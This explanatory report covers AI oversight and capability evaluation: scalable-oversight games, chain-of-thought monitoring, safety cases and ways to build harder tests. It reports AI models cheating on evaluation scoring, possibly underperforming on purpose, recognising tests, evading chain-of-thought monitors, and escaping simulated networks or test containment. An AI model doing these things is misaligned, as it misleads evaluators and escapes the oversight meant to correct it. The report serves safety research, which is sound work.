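*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies how oversight changes with capability by having language models play games against each other. One side, the Guard, acts as the overseer, and the other, the Houdini, tries to defeat the oversight. The researchers paired many models in both roles and used the results to give each model separate Elo ratings as Guard and Houdini. In Elo, a rating system from chess, a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one.

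They then compared these ratings with each model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, which they used as a proxy for general ability. They expected three phases. At first, a model is too weak to play, and slight improvements in general ability don't help. Skill at the game then rises with general ability until it reaches a ceiling, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw. A simple counting game showed all three phases.

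The games that stood in for real oversight gave mixed results. The success rates below are for a first overseer 400 general Elo points weaker than the final model:

| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Oversight success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify and vote out one hidden killer | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters barely change | 51.7% |
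| Backdoor Code | An auditor looks for hidden malicious behaviour in a program | Both sides improve, attackers faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Monitors improve, escaping AIs barely change | 9.4% |

Even the highest rate is about what a judge would get by guessing between two debaters. Engels and colleagues also found that success rates fell further against stronger systems.

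These rates allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. In one theoretical example, the final model is 500 points more capable than the first overseer, and an overseer has a 200-point advantage in the game over an equally capable attacker. Direct oversight would succeed 15% of the time. With one intermediate model halfway between them, each step would succeed 43% of the time, and the whole chain 18%, because both steps have to succeed. With two intermediate models, the chain would succeed 16% of the time. Intermediate models help a little here, but a developer would need to know how capable each one was to choose the best number.

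The same equations show when the gap between a model and its overseer is enough to predict success. Let *g* be the overseer's general rating and *g* + Δ the model's. In the phase where skill rises steadily, the model's lead in the game is

*lead = k + (m_H − m_G) × g + m_H × Δ*

Here *k* is a constant for the game, and *m_H* and *m_G* are the amounts that the Houdini and the Guard gain from each extra point of general ability. If both gain equally, only the gap Δ matters. If the Houdini gains more, as in Backdoor Code, oversight becomes less effective as both models improve, even if Δ stays the same. If the Houdini gains almost nothing, as in Debate and Wargames, the developer should concentrate on getting a better overseer.

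The numbers may not apply to real oversight. Engels and colleagues calculated the success rates from their theory and the fitted ratings rather than observing them in play. In Backdoor Code, the hidden flaws were simple and often obvious to people. In Wargames, the models only wrote escape plans, which is much easier than carrying them out, and another model decided what happened. The stronger models also used much the same strategies as the weaker ones, so the flat line for attackers might reflect the game's design. All the models were from 2025 or earlier. The results are good evidence that oversight can depend on capability in very different ways, but weaker evidence for any specific figure, such as a 10% success rate at a particular gap.

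### Reading a model's reasoning

Much of today's oversight depends on reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, called such monitoring a new and fragile opportunity for safety. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and final answers.

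Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. As OpenAI explained, a model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues proposed a metric for monitorability and a set of tests that developers could use to track it. They warned that changing training methods or data, or making models larger, might reduce it.

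GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found Astra better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. But Astra behaved better than Sol in OpenAI's alignment tests. The control-style safety argument was therefore weaker for Astra than for Sol, while the argument from trustworthiness was stronger.

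A developer cannot simply substitute evidence of alignment for oversight, because it partly relies on the chain of thought to learn whether a model is aligned. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) describes chain-of-thought monitoring as OpenAI's main bet for checking how its models behave outside their training situations. If a model's reasoning becomes less informative, evidence of its good behaviour also becomes less convincing. OpenAI concluded that researchers need ways to check alignment that do not depend on the chain of thought.

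Pachocki, who is OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the company's ability to rely on this monitoring was "progressively diminishing". He gave three reasons:

- OpenAI tries not to train models on how their reasoning looks, so that they have no incentive to hide anything in it. But models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools, many of which OpenAI has to supervise.
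- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Models are becoming much smarter even when they do not reason in words at all.

The last of these suggests measuring how long a task a model can do without reasoning in words. OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra hid reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and inferred that evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Suppose a model can do tasks that take a skilled person ten minutes without writing anything down, but a particular act of sabotage would take that person two hours. The model would have to reason in words to carry it out, which would give a monitor a chance to notice. If a successor could do two-hour tasks without reasoning in words, that part of the argument would fail. Evaluators could track this by giving each new model progressively longer harmless tasks and preventing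 it from reasoning in words.

Pachocki thought these problems might be solvable. He hoped to combine reading a model's reasoning with monitors that have direct access to its internal activity. Still, he expected confidence in monitoring to become a growing bottleneck for AI progress.

### Safety cases for models still in training

A model's abilities change during training, so oversight that is strong enough at the start of a run may be too weak by the end. In September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, and eventually full safety cases, before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks.

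According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines covered alignment training, containment and monitoring, and applied only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment. They asked developers to keep tamper-proof records of what agents do and to prevent automated graders from seeing a model's reasoning. They also recommended attacking the containment with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. A checkpoint is a good stand-in for the model at the time of the test, but the model may be considerably stronger by the end of the run.

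*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, describes guidelines under which a member of another team writes a dissenting report identifying possible flaws in the safety case, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The company also needs a plan for pausing all related runs when a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case. A checkpoint that was much better at hacking than expected could also invalidate it.

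*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November, OpenAI required every research job that runs AI agents to have an approved safety case. The company's new Control Room system could cut off a job's access to the model within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. This lets the company act quickly once it knows that a safety case has failed, but a person or a monitor still has to detect the failure.

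Clymer and colleagues proposed a way to keep safety cases up to date. Regulators would approve a system for a limited period and reassess it before renewing the approval, much as they renew certificates in other industries. In the meantime, auditors would keep checking whether the safety case still held and revoke the approval if it did not. Clymer and colleagues wrote mainly about deployment but thought developers could adapt their framework to training decisions.

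How often the developer must update the case depends on the margin *L* − *e* and how fast it is shrinking. Suppose that the model's ability to defeat its oversight rises by *r* points a week, that the developer tests it every *d* weeks, and that testing and responding take *w* weeks. The oversight stays strong enough if

*r* × (*d* + *w*) < *L* − *e*

If the margin is 120 points, the model improves by 20 points a week and the developer needs one week to respond, the developer has to test more often than every five weeks. If the model improves by 40 points a week, the limit drops to two weeks. The developer cannot work out these intervals from a test that shows only whether the oversight still works, because the result would stay the same until the margin was gone.

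Nobody has a reliable scale for these points, and abilities may rise in jumps. A developer could still apply the principle by testing more often when recent checkpoints have improved quickly, and by strengthening the overseers before the margin gets small.

### Distance from the threshold or from the overseers

All of this concerns the distance between the model and its overseers, *L* − *e*. There is a good case that the distance above the original threshold, *c* − *T*, no longer matters here.

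In a control-style argument, the developer already grants that the model could cause severe harm if nothing stopped it, so showing that it could do so more easily does not contradict the argument. A model can become better at biology without becoming better at escaping from a sandbox. Conversely, a successor with identical biology and hacking scores might be harder to oversee because it reveals less in its chain of thought. Installing a better monitor strengthens the argument without changing how far the model is above the threshold. On this view, evaluators should leave out the harder capability tests and test the model against its actual overseers, including by having it attack its own containment.

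This view is right about which distance comes first but goes too far in treating the other as irrelevant. In cybersecurity the two overlap, as they did in the Hugging Face incident, so a jump in performance on harder hacking tasks is a warning about containment. They overlap much less in biology.

No overseer is perfect, so how reliable oversight must be also depends on how much harm a failure could cause. Clymer and colleagues recommended that regulators accept lower probabilities for more extreme outcomes. Suppose a regulator accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of an incident that costs billions of dollars, but only a 1 in 100,000 chance of one that kills millions of people. If the old model could cause only the first and its successor could cause the second, the oversight would have to fail a hundred times less often, even if the successor were no better at evading it. The developer would need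 to measure how much harm the successor could cause to know that the requirement had changed.

OpenAI has proposed another reference point, human ability. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary on ai-today.org, reports that under Altman and Brockman's proposal, developers would limit how far future systems can exceed human abilities and raise the limits as people become more capable and confidence in safety grows. The first safety check would concern how well people can monitor the model. Human ability makes some sense as a reference point if people are the final overseers, but less where AI systems do most of the monitoring, since those systems can improve without people becoming more capable. OpenAI did not specify where the limit should be or how a developer would pass the check.

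Whichever distance evaluators choose, they need tests in which the monitor catches some sabotage attempts and misses others. If a monitor catches all 200 staged attempts by the current model and all 200 by its successor, the developer cannot tell whether the margin has shrunk. If both models always get past the monitor, the developer cannot tell how much the monitor must improve.

Engels and colleagues paired every overseer with every attacker, which offers a partial remedy. A developer could test its new model against an older, weaker monitor. If that monitor caught 90% of the previous model's attempts but only 60% of the new model's, the new model would have gained about 310 Elo points relative to that monitor, even if the current monitor still caught everything. Tests of harmful ability have no weaker opponent to substitute, so when a model completes every task, evaluators have to build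 harder ones.

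## Building tasks hard enough to measure capability above the threshold

Harder tasks help only if evaluators know how much harder they are than the old ones. Otherwise, evaluators cannot compare the new scores with the previous ones.

### From success rates to a position on a scale

Exam designers solve this problem with item response theory, which gives every task a difficulty *b* and every test-taker an ability *θ* on the same scale. In its simplest form, the chance that a model completes a task is

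*P = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))*

If the model's ability equals the task's difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. Each extra unit of ability multiplies its odds of success by about 2.7. Elo ratings use the same formula, with an opponent's rating in place of the task's difficulty, and one unit of ability equals about 174 Elo points.

Suppose evaluators build a graded series with three rungs, each a set of equally difficult tasks. The formula predicts these results for two models:

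| Rung | Difficulty | Success rate at ability 2 | Success rate at ability 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0 | 88% | 95% |
| Middle | 2 | 50% | 73% |
| Hard | 4 | 12% | 27% |

The stronger model scores 23 percentage points higher than the weaker one on medium-difficulty tasks, but only 7 points higher on easy tasks. Evaluators therefore learn most from tasks that a model completes about half the time.

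OpenAI has published results for tasks resembling a graded series, drawn from its own research work. In March 2026, its coding agents completed 23% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 13% of those that would take four to eight. By autumn, the rates were 46% and 35%, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). In the formula's units, the agents gained about 1.0 on the shorter tasks and 1.3 on the longer ones, close enough for a single scale to describe the change fairly well. However, OpenAI warned that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved.

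Evaluators can estimate each task's difficulty from the results of many models, but the resulting units have no meaning outside the test. METR instead measures difficulty by how long people need to do a task. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no existing test was both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR therefore combined three sets of tasks on a single time scale, ranging from steps that take a software developer a few seconds to research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

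To place a model on that scale, METR fits a logistic curve to its success rates and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, called the model's 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

A scale like this can support planning in a way that a pass-or-fail result cannot. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, it extrapolated the capability trend to judge the risk from the next six months of development, assuming the trend would continue.

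### Ten successes out of ten

Suppose a model completes all ten tasks on the top rung. A model whose true success rate is *p* does this with probability *p*¹⁰, which is below 5% if *p* is below about 74%. Evaluators can therefore be 95% confident that the model succeeds at least 74% of the time on tasks like these. That puts its ability at least one unit above the rung but gives no upper limit.

The result also doesn't usefully predict how the model would do on the next rung. If that rung is four units harder, a model at the lower bound would complete 5% of the tasks there, while a model whose ability is ten units above the old rung would complete more than 99%. Both are consistent with ten successes out of ten. Running more tasks of the same difficulty doesn't help much, because 100 successes out of 100 would raise the lower bound on the success rate to 97% but still set no upper bound on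 the model's ability.

METR has had a milder form of this problem, because it had only a few tasks that the strongest models failed. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported that METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is about 13 times the bottom, or 3.7 doublings. If horizons double every four months, as they did more recently, the uncertainty about this one model equals 15 months of progress.

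Even the middle of METR's scale has had few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that when METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, only six tasks were in the two-to-four-hour range, and most of those were cybersecurity contests. The model may have done poorly on them because it was weak at hacking rather than at long tasks in general. In January 2026, METR was working to raise the ceiling of its measurements (METR, 2026).

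### Fresh tasks and unsolved ones

The simplest way to extend a test is to write more tasks of the same kind. This helps most when the developer suspects contamination, meaning the model saw the tasks or their solutions during training. Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is, so even a perfect score may not establish a lower bound on its capability.

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop working exploits for known security flaws. Because the model might have learned about those flaws in training, OpenAI built an internal version from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI labelled the set June–August 2026. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on this set and used far fewer tokens.

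OpenAI's new set resolved the concern about contamination, but its tasks were not necessarily harder. It had only 20 tasks, so even if a model solved all of them, the 95% lower bound on its success rate would be 86%. Evaluators would also soon need another set, because this one will stay fresh only until a later model trains on data that covers those flaws.

Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Tasks like that have no answer key, but evaluators can still score them by checking whether the exploit works. OpenAI went further by having experts work with the model to attack a browser and an operating system that their makers had hardened. Astra found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working exploits, which was part of the evidence for rating it Critical.

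Such a result is strong evidence about whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it gives little information about how far. Nobody knows how many unknown flaws the browser contained or how hard they were to find. If the next model finds three flaws where Astra found two, it may be more capable, or it may have had an easier target. To make the exercise a step on a scale of capability, evaluators would have to give several models the same targets, tools and amount of expert help, and count failures as well as successes.

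### Longer chains

Evaluators can also join many steps into one task. In cybersecurity, they do this with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that people or models can attack without harming anyone. AISI has a range that takes 32 steps to complete. Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and a newer version completed it in 6 of 10 in May.

Long chains reveal small improvements. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that completed the chain 30% of the time would succeed at each step 96.3% of the time, and one that completed it 60% of the time would succeed at each step 98.4% of the time. Evaluators might well dismiss that difference as noise on a test of single steps, but it doubles the success rate over the whole chain. Real steps vary in difficulty, so a model may get stuck repeatedly at the same one, and evaluators learn more if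 they record where each attempt ended.

Ten attempts are still very few. In the formula's units, the newer version gained about 1.25, but the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.6 to 3.1. If the two versions were equally capable, chance would put the newer one at least this far ahead nearly one time in five. AISI's result makes an improvement likely but doesn't establish it, and the size of any improvement is very uncertain.

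Chains also become a less efficient way to add difficulty as models get more reliable. A model that completes 32 steps 90% of the time would need a chain of about 210 similar steps before its success rate fell to 50%. Building a network with that many steps would take a lot of work, and it would mostly test persistence. Defences add a different kind of difficulty. AISI's hardened Zero Energy network separated Sol from the two Astra models very clearly, but its success rates couldn't separate the Astra models from each other.

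### Demanding reliability

Evaluators can also keep the same tasks and require a higher success rate. When Mythos Preview reached the top of METR's scale in May 2026, Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the tasks were exhausted only at a 50% success rate, and that there was plenty of room left if METR required 80%, and more at 95%.

A model's time horizon can vary greatly with the success rate required. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, that model's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but 27 minutes at 80%. Extending a logistic curve through those two points to 95% would give about two minutes.

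Reporting a model's 80% time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time) instead of its 50% horizon leaves more room to measure stronger models, but both horizons come from the same curve fitted to the same attempts, so the switch adds no information about the hardest tasks. To get that information, evaluators have to repeat each task many times. Distinguishing a model that succeeds 95% of the time from one that succeeds 98% of the time takes about 500 attempts per model. At those success rates, a few faulty tasks could also account for most of the failures.

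How much reliability matters depends on the threat. An attacker who can easily retry gains little from a more reliable model, because one that succeeds half the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in ten independent attempts. Someone who would be caught after a single mistake needs a far more reliable model. Evaluators could therefore require low reliability for finding software flaws offline and high reliability for staying undetected in a monitored network.

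### Cost and speed

If two models succeed every time, one may still be faster or cheaper. AISI could distinguish GPT-6.2 Astra from GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy this way. OpenAI's comparison of token use on the V8 flaws measures something similar.

METR has built a metric on this idea. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget and the person above it. METR tried the metric on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps.

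METR estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, to gain each further 1% of speed. It then gave six models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a recent record. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

Such a task is useful because it has no pass mark, so a stronger model can always score higher until nobody can make the training any faster. Its weakness is the estimate of human effort. METR interviewed two of the contest's most active contributors and asked an AI model to estimate the effort behind each improvement, but METR stressed that the resulting figure was very uncertain. Evaluators who wanted an expenditure horizon for hacking would have to find out what a professional team spends to break into the same hardened network, because AISI's runs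 show only the model's costs.

### When nobody has timed the task or knows the answer

The longer a task is, the harder it is for evaluators to learn how long people need for it. METR's January 2026 set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five and relied on estimates for the rest. An estimate of 20 hours for a task that takes 40 would be one doubling too low, which is equivalent to four months of progress at the recent rate. These errors average out over many tasks only if the estimates are as likely to be too high as too low.

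Human completion times also become harder to interpret. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) pointed out that all its tasks are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months involves collaboration. It asked whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could replace someone on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it could do the job with no feedback at all. METR could not answer because it had no tasks with repeated human interaction.

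Evaluators don't need human completion times if they only want to compare models. They can use the logistic formula to estimate task difficulties from the models' own results, and still measure how many units a successor gains. But most capability thresholds are defined by what people can do, and a scale built from models alone has no link to that. Evaluators couldn't tell from a score of 7 on such a scale whether the model could replace a world-leading virologist.

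Lacking an answer key is worse, because evaluators then can't be sure that the model succeeded. A review on emptysqua.re of METR's work identifies this as the main question for month-long tasks. Hacking is easier to assess, since evaluators can check automatically whether a break-in worked, even if nobody knew it was possible. They can't automatically check the quality of a new research agenda or a pathogen design, so they need human judges, who may disagree and may not recognise work better than their own.

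METR moved towards harder tasks in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, used an index called the MCI as well as time horizons, and concluded that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that it estimated would take people far longer than its original tasks, along with more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

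In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, which may explain these poor results.

These tasks can measure models more capable than current ones, as the hardest tasks in an evaluation should. But if every model scores zero, the scores can't distinguish between them. Evaluators would need easier tasks of the same kind, such as finding the flaw in an existing evaluation, to see whether models were getting closer to solving the hardest ones. They would also have to keep the judges' standards constant, perhaps by mixing old submissions with new ones without telling the judges which were which.

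### Cheating

METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how badly cheating can distort a measurement. Cheating means getting credit without doing the task as the evaluators intended, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. METR estimated the model's horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. Counting those attempts as failures must give a lower estimate than leaving them out, and counting them as successes a higher one.

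The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. At one doubling every four months, the choice of scoring rule can change the figure by more than a year and a half of progress would.

None of the rules is clearly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate the model's ability, since it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for a skill it didn't use. Leaving it out may overestimate the model's ability, because models may cheat most on the tasks they find hardest. For a risk assessment, reporting METR's full range is more honest than choosing any one of the three numbers. Some kinds of cheating are also evidence of dangerous ability, since a model that breaks into the scoring system has shown some hacking ability.

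Evaluators can fix the flaw and run the task again. METR (2026) has worked on automated monitors that search transcripts for cheating and signs of deliberate underperformance. Developers can also train models not to cheat. In OpenAI's decoy test, Astra ignored the shortcuts that Sol often tried to take, so evaluators could be more confident that Astra had succeeded without cheating.

### Models that recognise tests or hold back

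A model may also do worse on a test than it could. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argued that tests can therefore never establish upper bounds on a model's capability. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one type of flaw. With better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts.

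Going from 5% to 71% without changing the model is a gain of nearly four in the formula's units, about three times the gain AISI's results suggest between the two versions of Mythos Preview. According to flyingpenguin's *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down*, AISI also found in June 2026 that models completed harder tasks when they had more tokens and more attempts. Because a model's position on the scale depends on its tools and budget, evaluators should report the model, tools and budget together.

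Deliberate underperformance is a harder problem because the model might hide the abilities that matter most. To do this selectively, it would have to recognise tests of dangerous capability. In a study summarised in METR's *Notes*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor had AI agents examine 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. They found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the environment looks fake or the task looks like a honeypot.

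That finding is more damaging for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability. A model that behaves well because it has spotted a honeypot spoils the result, but a capability test still works if the model recognises it and tries its best. However, it is hard to tell whether a model is trying. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some of OpenAI's biology tests while showing more signs of recognising evaluations. thezvi wondered about underperformance, though he was more worried about it in general than about these scores. The small decline could just as easily be noise.

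Evaluators have some partial remedies. They can train the model on similar tasks, which makes it harder for the model to keep pretending to be less capable, but Barnett and Thiergart pointed out that this requires examples of good answers. Nobody has such examples for abilities beyond any human's. METR has also developed ways to probe models for reasoning about being tested.

The logistic formula provides another check, because it makes it unlikely that a model will fail easy tasks but complete hard ones. The Frontier Model Forum likewise treats very uneven performance on similar tasks as a possible sign of a faulty assessment. A model could defeat this check by failing every task above a certain difficulty, as a weaker model would, but doing so consistently across many tasks would be hard without knowing how difficult the evaluators thought each one was.

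For these reasons, a harder test is more reliable for showing that safeguards need strengthening than for showing that they can stay as they are.

### The cost and danger of hard tests

Running the models often costs less than measuring how long people need for difficult tasks, which takes a lot of skilled labour. AISI's successful Zero Energy runs cost a few hundred dollars each. If evaluators had three experts attempt each of 20 tasks, at 160 hours per task and $150 an hour, the experts would cost $1.44 million, even if none of them gave up and had to be replaced. Each attempt would take about a month, so the next model might be released before the measurements were finished.

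The Frontier Model Forum suggested that developers might run the most realistic and expensive studies periodically instead of for every model, and apply the results to other models of similar ability. Evaluators could treat harder tasks the same way, paying for a few well-measured ones and using cheaper tasks to estimate where each new model falls between them. This works only as long as the expensive tasks are still too hard for newly released models.

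Making tests of dangerous abilities harder also makes them more hazardous. In biology, the most realistic task would be to make the weapon, which would be dangerous and illegal, so evaluators use harmless substitutes and have to assume that skill at those carries over to weapon-making. In cybersecurity, they can test the real skill on a simulated network, but a model strong enough to complete the test may also be strong enough to escape the network, as OpenAI learned in July.

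The obvious response is better isolation. METR has also built a monitor that reviews an agent's actions one at a time and can block them during a test. When METR described the monitor in September 2026, it listed the claims that would have to be true for the monitor to be effective. Listing them is the right approach because a monitor that works on today's models could fail on the models the harder test was designed for.

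*How to game the METR plot* noted that METR had published descriptions of many of its tasks, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on the same subjects. Evaluators can avoid this by keeping the tasks private, which they would probably want to do with hazardous ones anyway, but then outsiders can't check whether the tasks are sound.

### Hard tests and the real threat

A very hard test can still be a poor guide to what a model could do in the world. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin emphasised that most of METR's tasks can be scored by a computer, involve no competing agents and carry little penalty for mistakes. He also criticised METR's sample of human testers as small and biased. METR itself found that models did much worse on less structured, "messier" tasks.

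Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's time horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google and concluded that the horizons greatly overstate what models can do in real research. OpenAI's figures support this. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon on METR's tasks was about 16 hours in May, but several months later OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% at monitoring training runs to 25% at writing code for running and serving models. That gap is 2.4 log-odds units, more than twice what the agents had gained on the two-to-four-hour tasks since March.

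One alternative to building harder tests is to study the real work directly. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access so that it could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check most of the reasoning behind them. Much of the redacted evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation.

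This approach suits the automation of AI research, because that work already happens inside the companies. Nobody can observe a representative sample of biological attacks, and a developer that waited for real cyberattacks would learn about its model's abilities too late. Evaluators still have to use tests for those threats.

Whether Naam's objection applies to these tests depends on what an attacker needs. Ordinary research is full of unclear goals and colleagues to consult, and an agent that handles these badly fails at much of the job. A hacker can choose the parts of the work that suit the model, such as searching software for flaws, and can see at once whether an exploit works. Test conditions are similar, so a cyber range with realistic defences can be a fairly good guide to the threat. Written biology tests are a poorer guide because they leave out the laboratory work. Even a realistic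 laboratory trial could overstate the threat because, as the Frontier Model Forum noted, participants are given the laboratory, the materials and a clear goal, which a real attacker would have to find alone.

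## General capability scales as a substitute for domain tests

Hard tests are expensive and short-lived, and evaluators have to build them separately for biology, hacking and every other risk. They could instead track one general measure of capability that keeps working as models improve, and tie requirements to a model's position on it. OpenAI proposed this to the whole industry in November 2026, but Anthropic had tried a version of it three years earlier.

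### Effective compute

Effective compute is the amount of computation used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms that get more out of the same amount. If a new method achieves in one month what the old method would have achieved in two on the same hardware, the developer counts that month as two. A developer can estimate effective compute by measuring how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen, then calculating how much computation the old method would have needed to predict it equally well.

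Anthropic's 2023 policy set a sixfold buffer below the threshold, measured in effective compute. To apply the buffer, evaluators had to know how much effective compute a model would need before it could, for example, help a novice make a weapon. They could use effective compute to measure the gap between two models, but nobody had a reliable way to work out where the threshold lay. Anthropic later dropped the sixfold figure.

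### An index built from benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, combines the results of many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It fits nearly the same formula as exam designers do, but with whole benchmarks in place of single tasks and an extra number for how sharply scores on each benchmark rise with capability. Epoch can place an early model and a recent one on the same scale even if they have no useful benchmark in common, provided that models in between link their benchmarks. In principle, an index like this has no ceiling as long as someone keeps adding harder benchmarks.

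### Log-perplexity

Pachocki's measure needs no tasks at all. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, he proposed comparing models by how well they predict text. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its log-perplexity on a text of *N* tokens, also called cross-entropy loss, is

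*L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)*

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity itself is *e*^*L*. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as though it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI measures this on base models, which have finished pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text) but have not gone through reinforcement learning. The test text is a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, held out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The values below come from OpenAI's post and from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The middle column gives them as average probabilities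 (geometric means), assuming natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Average probability given to the right token | Abilities OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
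| 0.68 to 0.7 | 50–51% | Further transformative abilities, of an unknown kind |

Between GPT-3.5 and the model that began solving open mathematical problems, the average probability rose by only about ten percentage points.

Pachocki argued that pretraining creates most of a model's abilities and that later methods, such as prompting and reinforcement learning, draw them out. He expected progress in pretraining to remain informative even as benchmarks are replaced. Pretraining loss can also keep falling after a model reaches Critical, the highest level in OpenAI's framework. He thought AI might produce a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. A limit on loss would apply to those advances whether people or AI systems made them.

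The scale does have an end, because no model could predict the text perfectly, but nobody knows where it is. Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki's warning that, close to this floor, smaller gains in perplexity will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. To see why, suppose that loss falls with effective compute *C* as

*L = E + A × C^(−0.1)*

where *E* is the floor, *A* is a constant and the exponent is invented. Multiplying effective compute by six then removes about 16% of the loss above the floor. A model at 0.80 would reach 0.75 if the floor were 0.5, but 0.72 if it were 0.3. If a model were already at 0.60 and the floor were 0.5, the same sixfold increase would lower its loss by less than 0.02. A gap of 0.05 on this scale therefore doesn't correspond to any fixed gain in capability.

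### What the proposals would require

Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. The industry would start with one limit and add others later. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted that he did not give a value or a date for the first limit.

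Altman and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and thought that, alongside other evaluations, it was the most promising basis for the capability thresholds at which developers would have to demonstrate their safeguards.

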